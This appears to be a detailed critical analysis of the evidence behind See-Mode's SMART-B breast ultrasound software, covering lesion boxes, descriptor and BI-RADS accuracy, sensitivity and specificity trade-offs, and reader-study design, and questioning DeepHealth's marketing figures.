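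Other programs do not tie the diagnosis to the descriptors in this way. One is the network in *Deep Learning for Describing Breast Ultrasound Images with BI-RADS Terms* (Carrilero-Mardones, Parras-Jurado and colleagues, 2024), which also detects, describes and classifies tumours.

See-Mode writes only that SMART-B uses "machine learning algorithms". It does not explain how the software combines the two views, or whether the category comes from the descriptors or directly from the images. If the category comes directly from the images, the descriptors a radiologist sees beside it are not the reasons for it.

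According to the FDA summary, See-Mode trained SMART-B on more than 35,000 lesions from over 12 institutions in several parts of the world. *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound* reports that TaiHao trained BU-CAD on 1,687 lesions from 1,225 patients. A larger and more varied set usually helps, but label quality also matters. See-Mode does not say how many of its training lesions were cancers, or whether their labels came from biopsies or from radiologists' opinions. Software trained on radiologists' opinions also learns their habits, such as grading borderline lesions too high.

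The training images came from machines made by GE, Philips, Toshiba, Hitachi, Samsung, Canon and Siemens. The 972-patient test also included images from Mindray machines, which are not listed among the training machines. See-Mode reports similar results across manufacturers but gives no figures.

### Putting a box around the lesion

SMART-B next draws a box around the mass in each view. See-Mode scored each box against the experts' box, again requiring an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

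In the first view of the example, the correct box is 20 by 10 mm, an area of 200 mm². If the software's box is the same size but 5 mm too far to one side, the two share 15 × 10 = 150 mm² and together cover 200 + 200 − 150 = 250 mm². The IoU is 150 ÷ 250, or 0.60, so the box passes. With a shift of 7 mm, the boxes share 130 mm² and together cover 270 mm², so the IoU is 0.48 and the box fails.

The test is stricter for small lesions. A box of the right size can be out of position by just under a third of its length and still pass, which is 6.7 mm for this mass but only 1.7 mm for a 5 mm lesion. A box can also pass while leaving out much of the lesion. If it covers the full depth of the mass but only 11 mm of its 20 mm length, its IoU is 0.55, and the other 9 mm could include the most suspicious part of the edge.

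SMART-B scored 98.6%, failing on about 14 of the 972 lesions. See-Mode does not report whether both boxes had to pass when a lesion had two views, or how the software alone did at stricter cutoffs, where its score could be much lower. For the detector that Bunnell and colleagues trained on outlined lesions, average precision fell from 0.775 at an IoU of 0.5 to 0.528 at 0.75. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike See-Mode's score, takes false boxes into account, so these numbers are not comparable with SMART-B's 98.6%.

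The measuring marks may also have made the task easier. Sonographers put them at the edges of a lesion, so a network that trains on marked images may learn to look for the marks. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) documents this problem with 3,775 fetal ultrasound images, where a program's outlines changed along with the marks and text even when the picture underneath stayed the same. See-Mode does not say whether its test images had such marks. If many did, the 98.6% may partly reflect the sonographers' work, and the software could do worse on unmarked images.

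The most likely errors here are a box that includes some of the shadow below the mass, a box that cuts off one end of the mass, or a box around a nearby lobule of fat. The radiologist can remove a bad box but cannot redraw it.

### Describing the lesion

Suppose the software describes the mass as oval, parallel to the skin, circumscribed and hypoechoic, with no posterior features. The table gives See-Mode's "class-wise accuracy" score for each descriptor when the software works alone.

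| Group | Score for each descriptor |
|---|---|
| Shape | Round 92.1%, irregular 75.4%, oval 73.6% |
| Orientation | Parallel 82.3%, not parallel 82.4% |
| Margin | Indistinct 85.9%, spiculated 85.4%, microlobulated 82.8%, circumscribed 68.6%, angular 58.6% |
| Echo pattern | Hyperechoic 98.8%, complex cystic and solid 94.1%, anechoic 88.9%, heterogeneous 82.7%, isoechoic 80.0%, hypoechoic 61.6% |
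| Posterior features | Combined pattern 91.5%, shadowing 84.0%, enhancement 80.2%, none 72.4% |

The lowest scores are for angular margins and hypoechoic lesions. The angular score is odd because radiologists working without the software in the reader study scored 79.7% for angular margins and 55.6% for indistinct ones, almost the reverse of the software's results. The software may have different weaknesses from the radiologists, or two rows may have been swapped in one of the tables. DeepHealth should be able to say which.

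See-Mode does not define class-wise accuracy in the breast summary, and the meaning of the whole table depends on the definition. The score for hyperechoic lesions could be the share of them that the software labelled correctly. It could also be the share of all lesions that the software correctly classified as hyperechoic or not hyperechoic. Under that second definition, every lesion that is not hyperechoic, and that the software does not call hyperechoic, counts as a success, known as a correct rejection.

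Counting correct rejections raises the software's score on rare descriptors, even when it often misses them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lesions are hyperechoic, and the software finds 10 of them but wrongly labels 5 others hyperechoic. It is right about those 10 and about 975 of the 980 lesions that aren't hyperechoic, so it scores 98.5% despite missing half of the hyperechoic ones. It would score 98.0% if it never used the term.

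*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) warns that accuracy can mislead when some classes are much rarer than others, and describes balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. *Towards a Guideline for Evaluation Metrics in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) strongly discourages using accuracy to evaluate lesion outlines, because a program that marks the whole image as background can often score above 90%.

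See-Mode probably counted correct rejections. If it did, the scores for "parallel" and "not parallel" should be nearly equal, because a mistake about one is also a mistake about the other. They are 82.3% and 82.4%. The highest scores also tend to be for terms that are usually uncommon, such as "hyperechoic" and "combined pattern."

If so, the scores can be turned into a more useful figure: how often the software chose the right term within each group. Each wrong choice lowers two scores, one for the term the software should have used and one for the term it did use. Adding up the errors in a group and halving the total therefore gives the share of lesions with a wrong term. For shape, the errors are 7.9%, 24.6% and 26.4%, a total of 58.9%. Half of that is about 29%, so the software would have chosen the right shape for about 71% of lesions. The same calculation gives:

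- orientation: 82%
- posterior features: 64%
- echo pattern: 53%
- margin: 41%

These estimates assume that each lesion had exactly one correct term and one output term in each group. They are still a better guide than the table to how often a radiologist might need to correct the draft.

Radiologists often disagree about these terms, so a mismatch with the experts is not always a clear mistake. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, kappa was 0.66 for orientation but 0.41 for echo pattern and 0.33 for margin.

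Margin is nevertheless the first descriptor to check. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program on images and radiologists' descriptors, then retrained it with one group of descriptors removed at a time. Removing margin lowered the AUC the most, from 0.824 to 0.781. In the example, the software called the mass circumscribed, a label that would be wrong if any part of the edge were blurred.

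Software can also produce a correct descriptor from the wrong part of the image. Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, measured which areas their network relied on. For shape, margin and echo pattern, about 15% of the network's activity was inside the lesion area. When they used lesion outlines in training to discourage activity elsewhere, the share rose to about 82%, and the AUC for diagnosis rose from 0.869 to 0.892. See-Mode has not published a similar check of SMART-B, so a correctly placed box does not show that the software based its descriptors on the tissue inside it.

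### Choosing the BI-RADS category

The software now gives the mass a category, say 3. See-Mode reports an overall score of 75.8% for this step, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.8% to 76.7%. This score is probably not the percentage of masses for which the software chose the same category as the experts.

The score is a weighted average of the accuracies for each of the six categories. If these count correct rejections, a lesion placed in the wrong category still counts as mostly correct. For example, when the software outputs 3 for a lesion that the experts graded 4A, it is wrong about 3 and 4A but right that the lesion is not a 2, 4B, 4C or 5, so four of its six decisions are correct. With equal weights, a program that was wrong about every lesion would score 67%, and a score of 75.8% would mean an exact match for only about 27% of lesions. See-Mode does not publish its weights, and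 the share of exact matches could well be higher if some categories were much more common than others.

The narrow confidence interval also suggests that 75.8% is an average over six decisions per lesion. If it were simply the share of 972 lesions with a matching category, the interval would run from about 73% to 78.5%. The published interval is only about a third as wide, which is close to what such averaging would produce.

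See-Mode did define the measure for its thyroid product, SMART-T. According to the FDA summary, agreement for each level was the number of matching cases divided by the number of cases at that level. The thyroid software matched the experts' level in 63.8% of cases. Its lower score therefore does not show that it grades less accurately than the breast software.

An exact match of around 27% would be low but not unusual. Zhong and colleagues' program ranked the experts' category first for 28.5% of lesions, and most of its errors were in neighbouring categories. The eight radiologists in the same study also agreed poorly with one another (average kappa 0.234). Mistakes between categories 3 and 4A matter most, and See-Mode could show how often they happen by publishing a table of the software's categories against the experts'.

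### Missed cancers and false alarms

The accuracy of the software at the biopsy threshold is easier to judge, because See-Mode compared its output with the lesions' true diagnoses. It set two numerical targets for the 972-patient test and met both:

| Measure | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LROC area | Above 0.80 | 0.901 (0.881–0.923) |
| Sensitivity, with 4A or higher as positive | At least 85% | 94.7% (92.2–96.5%) |
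| Specificity, same threshold | In line with similar cleared software | 51.4% (47.2–55.6%) |

The LROC area counts a cancer as detected only if the software also locates it correctly. See-Mode gives no minimum for specificity and does not name the similar products, so readers cannot check that target. There was no pass mark for the categories and descriptors.

The published percentages correspond to these numbers of lesions:

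| | Cancer | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (4A or higher) | 414 | 260 |
| Not flagged (2 or 3) | 23 | 275 |
| Total | 437 | 535 |

The software flagged nearly half of the benign lesions. At a prevalence of 10%, which See-Mode treats as typical of a clinic, the PPV would be 17.8% and the NPV 98.9%. Among 1,000 lesions at that prevalence, the software would flag 95 of the 100 cancers and about 437 of the 900 benign lesions. If doctors followed its categories without question, they would send more than half of the women for biopsy. The real share might be smaller, since ordinary practice probably includes more simple cysts and other easily recognized benign lesions than this test did.

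See-Mode also says the NPV supports using the software for "ruling out malignant findings", since the NPV stays at 97.5% or more when the prevalence is between 5% and 20%. But at an NPV of 97.5%, 2.5% of the unflagged lesions are cancers, and BI-RADS category 3 allows a risk of no more than 2%. With the published sensitivity and specificity, the risk in unflagged lesions would exceed that limit once the prevalence rose above about 17%. A clinic that sees many high-risk patients should be especially careful with a category 2 or 3 from the software.

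See-Mode does not describe the 23 missed cancers, but some may have looked harmless. One likely kind is triple-negative cancer, which lacks three receptors that guide treatment and can look like a cyst or fibroadenoma on ultrasound. For *Training AI to Improve Distinction of Triple-Negative Invasive Breast Cancer*, researchers collected images of 1,786 masses from five American academic centres to train AI to tell them apart. See-Mode could report how many of the 23 were triple-negative and how many were very small. About 11% of the lesions in its test were under 5 mm.

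See-Mode says performance was similar across patient groups, including American Indian or Alaska Native women, who made up 0.2% of the sample, or about two people. Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander women made up 1.4%, or about 14. These groups are too small to show similar accuracy. The evidence is better for age, since the smallest age group, women under 40, had more than 100 patients.

### From the draft to the signed report

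SMART-B puts its results and the sonographer's measurements into a draft report. Axente says the draft includes the key findings and "impressions", the concluding part of a radiology report. The impression often also contains the recommendation, but See-Mode states in the FDA summary that the software is not intended to determine or recommend a course of action, so the radiologist must decide whether the patient needs follow-up or a biopsy.

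The radiologist can change anything in the draft. In the example, the radiologist looks at the images that have no measurement marks and sees that the lower edge of the mass is blurred. The radiologist therefore changes the margin from circumscribed to indistinct, raises the category from 3 to 4A, and recommends a biopsy instead of another scan in six months.

The radiologist needs to check each of these changes before signing the report. See-Mode does not say whether correcting a descriptor also updates the category or the impression, so a report could have an indistinct margin in the findings and "probably benign" in the conclusion. After removing a box, the radiologist has to make sure that no text from the rejected analysis remains. If the box was in the wrong place, the radiologist also has to describe and grade the real lesion without the software's help.

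The draft may also compare the exam with earlier ones. DeepHealth's product page, *Breast Solutions*, lists this feature for the breast ultrasound software. See-Mode did not report a test of it in the FDA summary. To compare a lesion over time, software has to match it to the right lesion in the earlier exam and read both sets of measurements correctly. Until DeepHealth publishes results for this feature, radiologists should check any reported growth against the original images.

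## How radiologists performed with the software

When SMART-B grades a lesion wrongly, the radiologist may correct the mistake or adopt it, so tests of the software alone cannot show how accurate the finished report will be. See-Mode therefore also ran a reader study, which produced DeepHealth's figure of 8% better sensitivity.

### Design of the study

Sixteen US board-certified radiologists each read 589 cases twice, once with the software (aided) and once without it (unaided), a month apart, for a total of 18,848 readings. The cases came from 589 women at nine US institutions. Of the lesions, 290 were malignant and 299 benign. As in the test of the software alone, biopsy or two years of follow-up established the diagnosis, and experts supplied the correct boxes, descriptors and BI-RADS categories.

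Four of the readers had at most three years of experience since certification, four had 4–7 years, three had 8–10 and five had 11 or more. This is a reasonable mix of experience, though the FDA summary doesn't include the number of breast imaging specialists.

The month between readings was meant to give the radiologists time to forget the cases. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on reader studies, recommends at least four weeks. The guidance formally excludes SMART-B's device class, but studies of those devices face the same problems. The FDA also describes a cross-over design, in which each radiologist reads half the cases with the software first and the other half without it first, so that any benefit from seeing a case a second time cancels out.

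See-Mode does not report the order in which its radiologists read with and without the software. If they all read unaided first, practice or memory could account for some of the improvement. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of another program, six radiologists read unaided first and with the program only two weeks later, and the researchers acknowledge that the radiologists may have recognized some lesions. DeepHealth should be able to tell a buyer which order See-Mode used.

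### Allowing for differences between radiologists and between cases

A study like this samples both radiologists and patients. The software may help some radiologists much more than others, and it may help much more with some lesions than with others. A multi-reader analysis has to account for both kinds of variation, because a clinic will have different radiologists and patients from those in the study.

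For a simple average, such as the share of lesions a radiologist locates correctly, the uncertainty in the gain works roughly like this:

variance of the average gain ≈ R/16 + C/589 + M/(16 × 589)

R measures how much the gain varies between radiologists, and C measures how much it varies between cases. M covers the remaining variation, such as one radiologist's lapse on one case. Areas under a curve need a more complicated formula, but the principle is the same. Adding more cases does not shrink R/16, so a study with thousands of cases and three radiologists could still give a very uncertain estimate. Treating all 18,848 readings as independent would produce a confidence interval that was much too narrow.

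Without the software, radiologists differed widely in how well they localized lesions. They placed the box correctly on 93.3% of lesions on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.0% to 97.0%. Sampling 589 cases would alone produce an interval of about 91% to 95%, even if every radiologist had failed on the same lesions, so the extra width must come mostly from differences in how radiologists drew boxes. With the software, the average was 98.7% and the interval was 97.9% to 99.4%, about what the sampling of cases alone would produce. The differences between radiologists had almost disappeared, probably because most of them kept the software's box.

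### How the LROC area works

The study's main measure was the area under the LROC curve. With an ordinary ROC curve, a radiologist gets credit for rating a cancer case as suspicious even after looking at the wrong part of the image. *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, a 1975 paper from Johns Hopkins, described this problem and the stricter alternative of also requiring the correct location.

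The LROC curve works like the ordinary ROC curve, except that a cancer counts as found only if its box is also correct. See-Mode's main analysis counted a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.5. A benign lesion rated at or above the cutoff counts as a false alarm wherever its box is.

The LROC area is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer has a correct box and gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen benign lesion. In the earlier example, the two cancers were graded 5 and 4A and the three benign lesions 2, 3 and 4B. The cancer ranked higher in five of the six pairs, so the ordinary AUC was 0.83. If the box around the cancer graded 5 is badly placed, all three of its pairs count as failures. Only two of the six pairs still count as successes, so the LROC area is 0.33, even though the radiologist's grades are unchanged.

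For the same reason, the LROC area often cannot reach 1. *A Flexible Three-Dimensional Hetero-phase Computed Tomography Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC) Detection Algorithm* (2021), a study of liver cancer detection, notes that the curve levels off below 100% when some boxes fail the location test. See-Mode's unaided radiologists placed a correct box on 92.1% of cancers, so their area could not have exceeded 0.921, even with perfect grading.

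See-Mode's test also differs from a typical LROC test, such as the one in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026), where observers search images that may contain no lesion. Every case in See-Mode's study had a lesion, so the LROC area measures how well radiologists outline a lesion and tell cancer from benign disease, but not how well they recognize normal tissue.

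### The two main results

| Measure | Unaided | Aided | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LROC area, IoU above 0.5 (main result) | 0.824 | 0.897 | 0.073 (0.032–0.113) |
| LROC area, IoU above 0.6 | 0.752 | 0.846 | 0.094 (0.037–0.151) |
| LROC area, IoU above 0.7 | 0.615 | 0.751 | 0.135 (0.065–0.206) |
| LROC area, IoU above 0.8 | 0.380 | 0.484 | 0.104 (0.038–0.170) |
| Ordinary AUC, location ignored | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.016 (0.007–0.025) |

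All the gains are statistically significant, and See-Mode reports that all 16 radiologists improved, presumably on the main result. But the ordinary AUC rose by less than a quarter as much as the main LROC area. Given 100 pairs, each with one cancer and one benign lesion, an unaided radiologist would rank about 89 correctly and an aided one about 91. The improvement is modest, though it means about 15% fewer ranking errors.

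### Why most of the larger gain comes from the boxes

The four LROC rows use the same readings and the same radiologists' ratings. Only the strictness of the location test changes, yet the gain rises from 0.073 to 0.135, then falls to 0.104. The position of the boxes must therefore have a large effect on the result.

A rough calculation shows how large. If box errors are about as common on easy cancers as on hard ones, the LROC area should be close to the share of cancers with a correct box multiplied by the ordinary AUC. The products nearly match the published areas:

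- unaided: 0.921 × 0.893 = 0.822 (published: 0.824)
- aided: 0.987 × 0.909 = 0.897 (published: 0.897)

About four-fifths of the gain in the main result comes from better-placed boxes. Improving only the boxes would have raised the area by 0.059, to 0.987 × 0.893 = 0.881, while improving only the ranking would have raised it by 0.015, to 0.921 × 0.909 = 0.837.

Better boxes would matter a great deal if unaided radiologists had been overlooking cancers or marking the wrong structure. Some of the failures may have been errors like these, but a radiologist can also fail by drawing a loose box around the right lesion. For example, a lesion of 10 by 6 mm has an area of 60 mm². A box that leaves 1.5 mm of space on every side measures 13 by 9 mm and has an IoU of 60 ÷ 117, or 0.51, which passes. A box that leaves 2 mm on every side measures 14 by 10 mm and has an IoU of 0.43, which fails.

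Many of the unaided boxes were probably drawn loosely. Dividing each unaided LROC area by the ordinary AUC estimates the share of cancers whose boxes pass at each IoU cutoff. This estimate falls from 92% at 0.5 to about 84% at 0.6, 69% at 0.7 and 43% at 0.8. Because so many boxes only just pass at each cutoff, some of those that failed at 0.5 were probably around the right lesion but narrowly missed the cutoff. See-Mode could settle this by reporting how many of the failed boxes did not touch the lesion.

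The same calculation for aided readings gives 53% at an IoU of 0.8. If radiologists mostly kept the software's boxes, nearly half of them would fall below that cutoff. The boxes are accurate enough to show which lesion the software analysed, but not to measure it.

These are See-Mode's localization results at the main cutoff:

| Lesions | Unaided | Aided | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
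| All 589 | 93.3% | 98.7% | 5.4 points (1.7 to 11.8) |
| 290 malignant | 92.1% | 98.7% | 6.6 points (3.3 to 11.6) |
| 299 benign | 94.5% | 98.7% | 4.2 points (−0.3 to 12.2) |

In DeepHealth's announcement, Axente cites localization accuracy above 98% but not the 93.3% that radiologists achieved unaided. In practice, the sonographer has usually already centred the image on the lesion and measured it, and radiologists do not normally draw boxes.

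### Changes in BI-RADS categories

Radiologists tended to choose higher categories with the software. See-Mode describes the changes in terms of positive and negative agreement but gives no numbers for either. For category 3, positive agreement is the share of the experts' category 3 lesions that the radiologists also put in category 3, and negative agreement is the share of all other lesions that the radiologists did not put in category 3.

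Positive agreement stayed high for category 2, changed little for 4A, 4B and 4C, and rose substantially for category 5. It fell for category 3, because aided radiologists upgraded more of the borderline lesions. These upgrades cross the biopsy threshold, so they probably account for many of the extra false alarms. Some of them may have been right, though, because agreement was measured against the experts' opinion, and a lesion they graded 3 can still turn out to be cancer.

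Negative agreement rose for categories 2, 3, 4A and 4B, but fell for 4C and 5. See-Mode calls the rise a sign of "improved specificity" in the lower and intermediate categories, but specificity in the usual sense fell. Negative agreement for category 3 also rises when radiologists send lesions for biopsy that they would otherwise have put in that category.

The drop for 4C and 5 means that radiologists put more lesions into the top categories than the experts would have. Doctors would biopsy these lesions either way, but the category affects how they interpret the result. If the biopsy of a category 5 lesion comes back benign, they usually suspect that the needle missed the cancer, and the patient may need a second biopsy or surgery.

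### Almost no change in the descriptors

The software barely changed how well radiologists described lesions. Of the 20 descriptor scores in the FDA summary, 8 rose and 12 fell. The largest rise was for "not parallel", from 76.3% to 79.8%, and the largest fall was for "isoechoic", from 94.3% to 89.5%. All five margin scores fell, though most only slightly.

If these scores count correct rejections, as those for the software alone probably do, the same calculation as before gives an estimate of how often the radiologists chose the right term:

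| Group | Radiologists unaided | Radiologists aided | Software alone (972 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 74% | 74% | 71% |
| Orientation | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| Posterior features | 71% | 71% | 64% |
| Echo pattern | 72% | 69% | 53% |
| Margin | 43% | 41% | 41% |

The software was much weaker than the radiologists on echo pattern. They seem to have overruled it often there, but they still did slightly worse with it than without it. The software did better than the radiologists only on orientation, which was also the only group in which they clearly improved when using it.

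See-Mode says every group of terms except margin met its acceptance criteria, with improvement in "one or more" terms. The criteria seem lenient, since echo pattern met them even though four of its six scores fell. The results therefore give a practice no reason to expect more accurate descriptions from the software, although it may still get more uniform wording and less typing.

### More cancers flagged, and more false alarms

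Radiologists' average sensitivity rose by 8.0 percentage points with the software (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 12.9). Their average specificity, which is not in the announcement, fell by 4.4 points (0.9 to 8.1). Both changes are statistically significant.

Among 1,000 patients with one lesion each, of whom 100 have cancer, radiologists using the software would flag about 8 more cancers (8.0% of 100). They would also flag about 40 more benign lesions (4.4% of 900).

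The public summary leaves out the sensitivity and specificity themselves and gives only the changes. They can be derived, however, from the predictive values that See-Mode recalculated for a cancer prevalence of 10%. The PPV was 18.7% unaided and 18.6% aided, and the NPV rose from 97.4% to 98.8%. For the unaided readings, with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the two equations are:

0.187 = 0.1*s* ÷ [0.1*s* + 0.9(1 − *c*)]

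0.974 = 0.9*c* ÷ [0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *s*)]

The solution is a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 58%. The same calculation for the aided readings gives about 94% and 54%. These four percentages are derived, not published, and rounding could shift them by a few tenths of a point. The differences between them, about 8 points up and 4 points down, match the published changes. This also confirms that the "8%" in the announcement means percentage points. In numbers of patients, the derived values give:

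| Per 1,000 patients, 100 with cancer | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 86 | 94 |
| Cancers not flagged | 14 | 6 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 374 | 412 |
| Benign lesions not flagged | 526 | 488 |

The increase in false alarms is 38 here instead of 40 because See-Mode rounded the predictive values.

The PPV hardly changes because about 17% of the extra flagged lesions (8 of roughly 48) are cancers, which is about the same share as among the other flagged lesions. See-Mode also reports that NPV rose by 8.9 points, but that figure applies only to the study sample, in which half the lesions were malignant. At a prevalence of 10%, the rise would be 1.4 points.

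With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity were close to the software's own, which were 94.7% and 51.4% on the larger set of 972 cases. See-Mode says the radiologists' specificity was lower because the software's false positives sometimes led them to flag benign lesions too.

All these figures are net changes in averages. The software may also have led some radiologists to downgrade cancers they had flagged unaided. See-Mode has not published counts of changes in each direction, although TaiHao did for BU-CAD.

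### Whether the sensitivity figure also depends on the boxes

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the number of additional women who would be sent for biopsy. See-Mode does not say whether a cancer counted as flagged if the radiologist graded it 4A or higher but boxed it badly. If such cancers did not count, better boxes would have raised the sensitivity as well as the LROC area.

Two patterns in the published numbers suggest this. First, the gain in sensitivity and its confidence interval (8.0 points, 4.6 to 12.9) are close to those for localizing cancers (6.6 points, 3.3 to 11.6). Second, the derived sensitivity of 86% is low for the AUC. In a standard statistical model with bell-shaped ratings, a reader with an AUC of 0.893 and a specificity of 58% would have a sensitivity of about 94%. Multiplying that by 92.1%, the share of cancers with a correct box, gives about 86%.

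Another possible explanation is that the radiologists used very different cutoffs, which would make their average sensitivity lower than the model predicts for a single reader. Cutoffs do vary widely. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues reported specificities from below 10% to 80% for individual radiologists reading mammograms.

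If See-Mode did require a correct box, the sensitivity of the grading alone would have risen from about 93% (86.0 ÷ 0.921) to 95% (94.1 ÷ 0.987). The software would then have led radiologists to recommend biopsy for about 2 more cancers in every 100, rather than 8. They would have graded the other 6 as suspicious without the software too, but boxed them too loosely or in the wrong place. It would be useful for a buyer to ask See-Mode how much of the improvement came from grading, which a single table could show.

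Results for SMART-B at other cutoffs would show whether its extra false alarms are mostly lesions graded 4A or whether some reach higher categories. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* gives nine radiologists' sensitivity and specificity with 4A, 4B and 4C in turn as the lowest positive category.

### See-Mode's defence of the trade-off

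One of See-Mode's two arguments in defense of the lower specificity is that sensitivity rose nearly twice as much as specificity fell. That ratio is correct (8.0 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8), but the two percentages refer to groups of different sizes. In a clinic, benign lesions far outnumber cancers, so a small drop in specificity affects many women. The table applies the published changes to 1,000 patients at different prevalences.

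| Cancer prevalence | More cancers flagged | More false alarms | False alarms per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 42 | 10 |
| 10% | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 35 | 2 |
| 49% (as in the study) | 39 | 22 | 0.6 |

The additional cancers found outnumber the additional false alarms only in a sample like the study's. The ratio between them is also uncertain. At a prevalence of 10%, the confidence intervals range from 5 to 13 more cancers found and from 8 to 73 more false alarms.

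See-Mode also argues that breast imaging prioritizes sensitivity because a missed cancer can mean a delayed diagnosis. BI-RADS supports this, as its standard advice is to biopsy a lesion whose chance of cancer is above 2%, which accepts up to 49 benign biopsies for each cancer. At a prevalence of 10%, about 17% of the additional lesions flagged with SMART-B would be cancers. Even if only 2 of the additional cancers were due to better grading, they would make up 2 of 42, or nearly 5%. The additional biopsies are therefore justified on average by the 2% threshold.

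The benefit to each woman is harder to estimate, because a cancer that is not flagged may still be found later. If the radiologist had put it in category 3, the patient would normally return for another scan in six months, so the software might bring the diagnosis forward by about that long. A cancer wrongly put in category 2 could go undetected for longer. The drawback is that more women have a needle biopsy, and the worry that comes with it, for a harmless lesion.

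Radiologists could also raise their sensitivity without software by sending more borderline lesions for biopsy. The best evidence that SMART-B does more than lower their cutoff for biopsy is the 0.016 gain in ordinary AUC, which does not depend on the cutoff. A practice whose radiologists already recommend many biopsies may therefore gain less from the software than one whose radiologists recommend fewer.

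### How far the results apply in a clinic

See-Mode took existing images from clinical registries, which is why Innolitics labels the submission "Real-World Evidence". But the radiologists read the images as part of a study, and their readings had no effect on any patient. Researchers have compared study readings with ordinary practice, mostly for mammography, and found that radiologists behave differently in the two settings.

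One reason is the share of cancers in the sample. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas and colleagues, most of whom worked at the FDA, ran five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists, using mammograms of women with dense breasts from a very large clinical trial. The table shows the results for digital mammograms in the three studies that had a screening-like mix of cases, next to those from the original trial.

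| Setting | Share with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Reader study | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| Reader study | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| Reader study | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

When cancers were more common in the reader studies, radiologists flagged more cases both with and without cancer, but their AUC hardly changed. In the SMART-B study, 49% of the lesions were cancers, so the radiologists probably flagged lesions more readily than they would in a clinic, where their unaided specificity may well be higher than 58% and their sensitivity lower than 86%. The software does not adjust its grading to the share of cancers. It could therefore help a radiologist who flags lesions less readily find more cancers than the study suggests, but also add more false alarms. The small gain in ordinary AUC is the See-Mode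 result least sensitive to the share of cancers.

Even an AUC comparison may not hold in another study. In the original trial, digital mammography had a higher AUC than film for women with dense breasts, 0.78 against 0.68, but all five reader studies slightly favoured film. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict to different statistical methods and image processing. They could not use the trial's original processing, and their monitors were not calibrated.

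*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* makes a more direct comparison. Researchers slipped 100 test mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases were cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half were cancers. According to Gallas and colleagues, radiologists marked more cases as cancer in the laboratory.

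In ordinary hospital work, Willis (2012) similarly found that junior doctors' sensitivity and specificity in reading X-rays changed with prevalence, most plausibly because the doctors adjusted their threshold in light of earlier results. See-Mode's predictive values at a prevalence of 10%, a PPV of 18.6% and an NPV of 98.8%, rely on the standard recalculation, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They are therefore approximations, and the values at clinics with different patients may differ by more than the formula predicts.

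The FDA warns in its guidance that radiologists may also read differently in a study, where their decisions do not affect patients. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. If this also holds for breast ultrasound, See-Mode's unaided results understate how well radiologists normally do, and the software has less room to help than those results suggest.

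Missing information could have the same effect. The FDA summary does not say whether See-Mode's readers had the mammograms, earlier scans and patient histories that radiologists normally use. The readers also could not rescan patients. Some of the cancers that the software helped them flag might have been obvious from a mammogram.

The study is also limited because See-Mode selected cases by age, lesion size, diagnosis and original BI-RADS category instead of including consecutive patients. The FDA notes that a study with many difficult cases can exaggerate the benefit of a program that helps most with such cases. Because every case needed a known diagnosis, the study also excluded women who had neither a biopsy nor two years of follow-up, and their lesions may have looked more clearly benign.

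Because every woman in the study had a lesion, the specificity of 54% applies only to benign lesions, not to normal tissue.

A study in a working clinic would avoid several of these problems. Axente writes that RadNet has validated the software "in live clinical settings under regulated research protocols", but the announcement includes no results or patient count from that work.

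## The claim of 37% less reading time

Axente writes that the software reduces radiologists' interpretation time by 37%. This is DeepHealth's third headline figure, and it is much harder to check than the gain in sensitivity. The footnote cites "Data on file" from the reader study submitted to the FDA, the same study that produced the sensitivity figure.

### Tracing the figure

See-Mode describes that study at length in the FDA summary, but gives no reading times and does not list time among what it measured. DeepHealth repeats the 37% on its product page, and Healthcare Dive reported it as the company's own finding. DeepHealth does not appear to have published the seconds per case, a confidence interval or a definition of "interpretation time". Without these, a buyer cannot tell whether the software saves ten seconds per exam or two minutes.

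See-Mode submitted the study to the FDA, but that does not mean the agency endorsed the 37% figure. The special controls for this class of software require evidence of better detection or diagnosis and do not mention speed. Manufacturers can still report reading times in their public summaries, as TaiHao did for BU-CAD. See-Mode left them out and has not explained why.

Axente lists the 37% under lesion characterization, the step in which the software describes the lesion, and gives no number for automated reporting. See-Mode may therefore have timed describing and grading the lesion but not writing the report.

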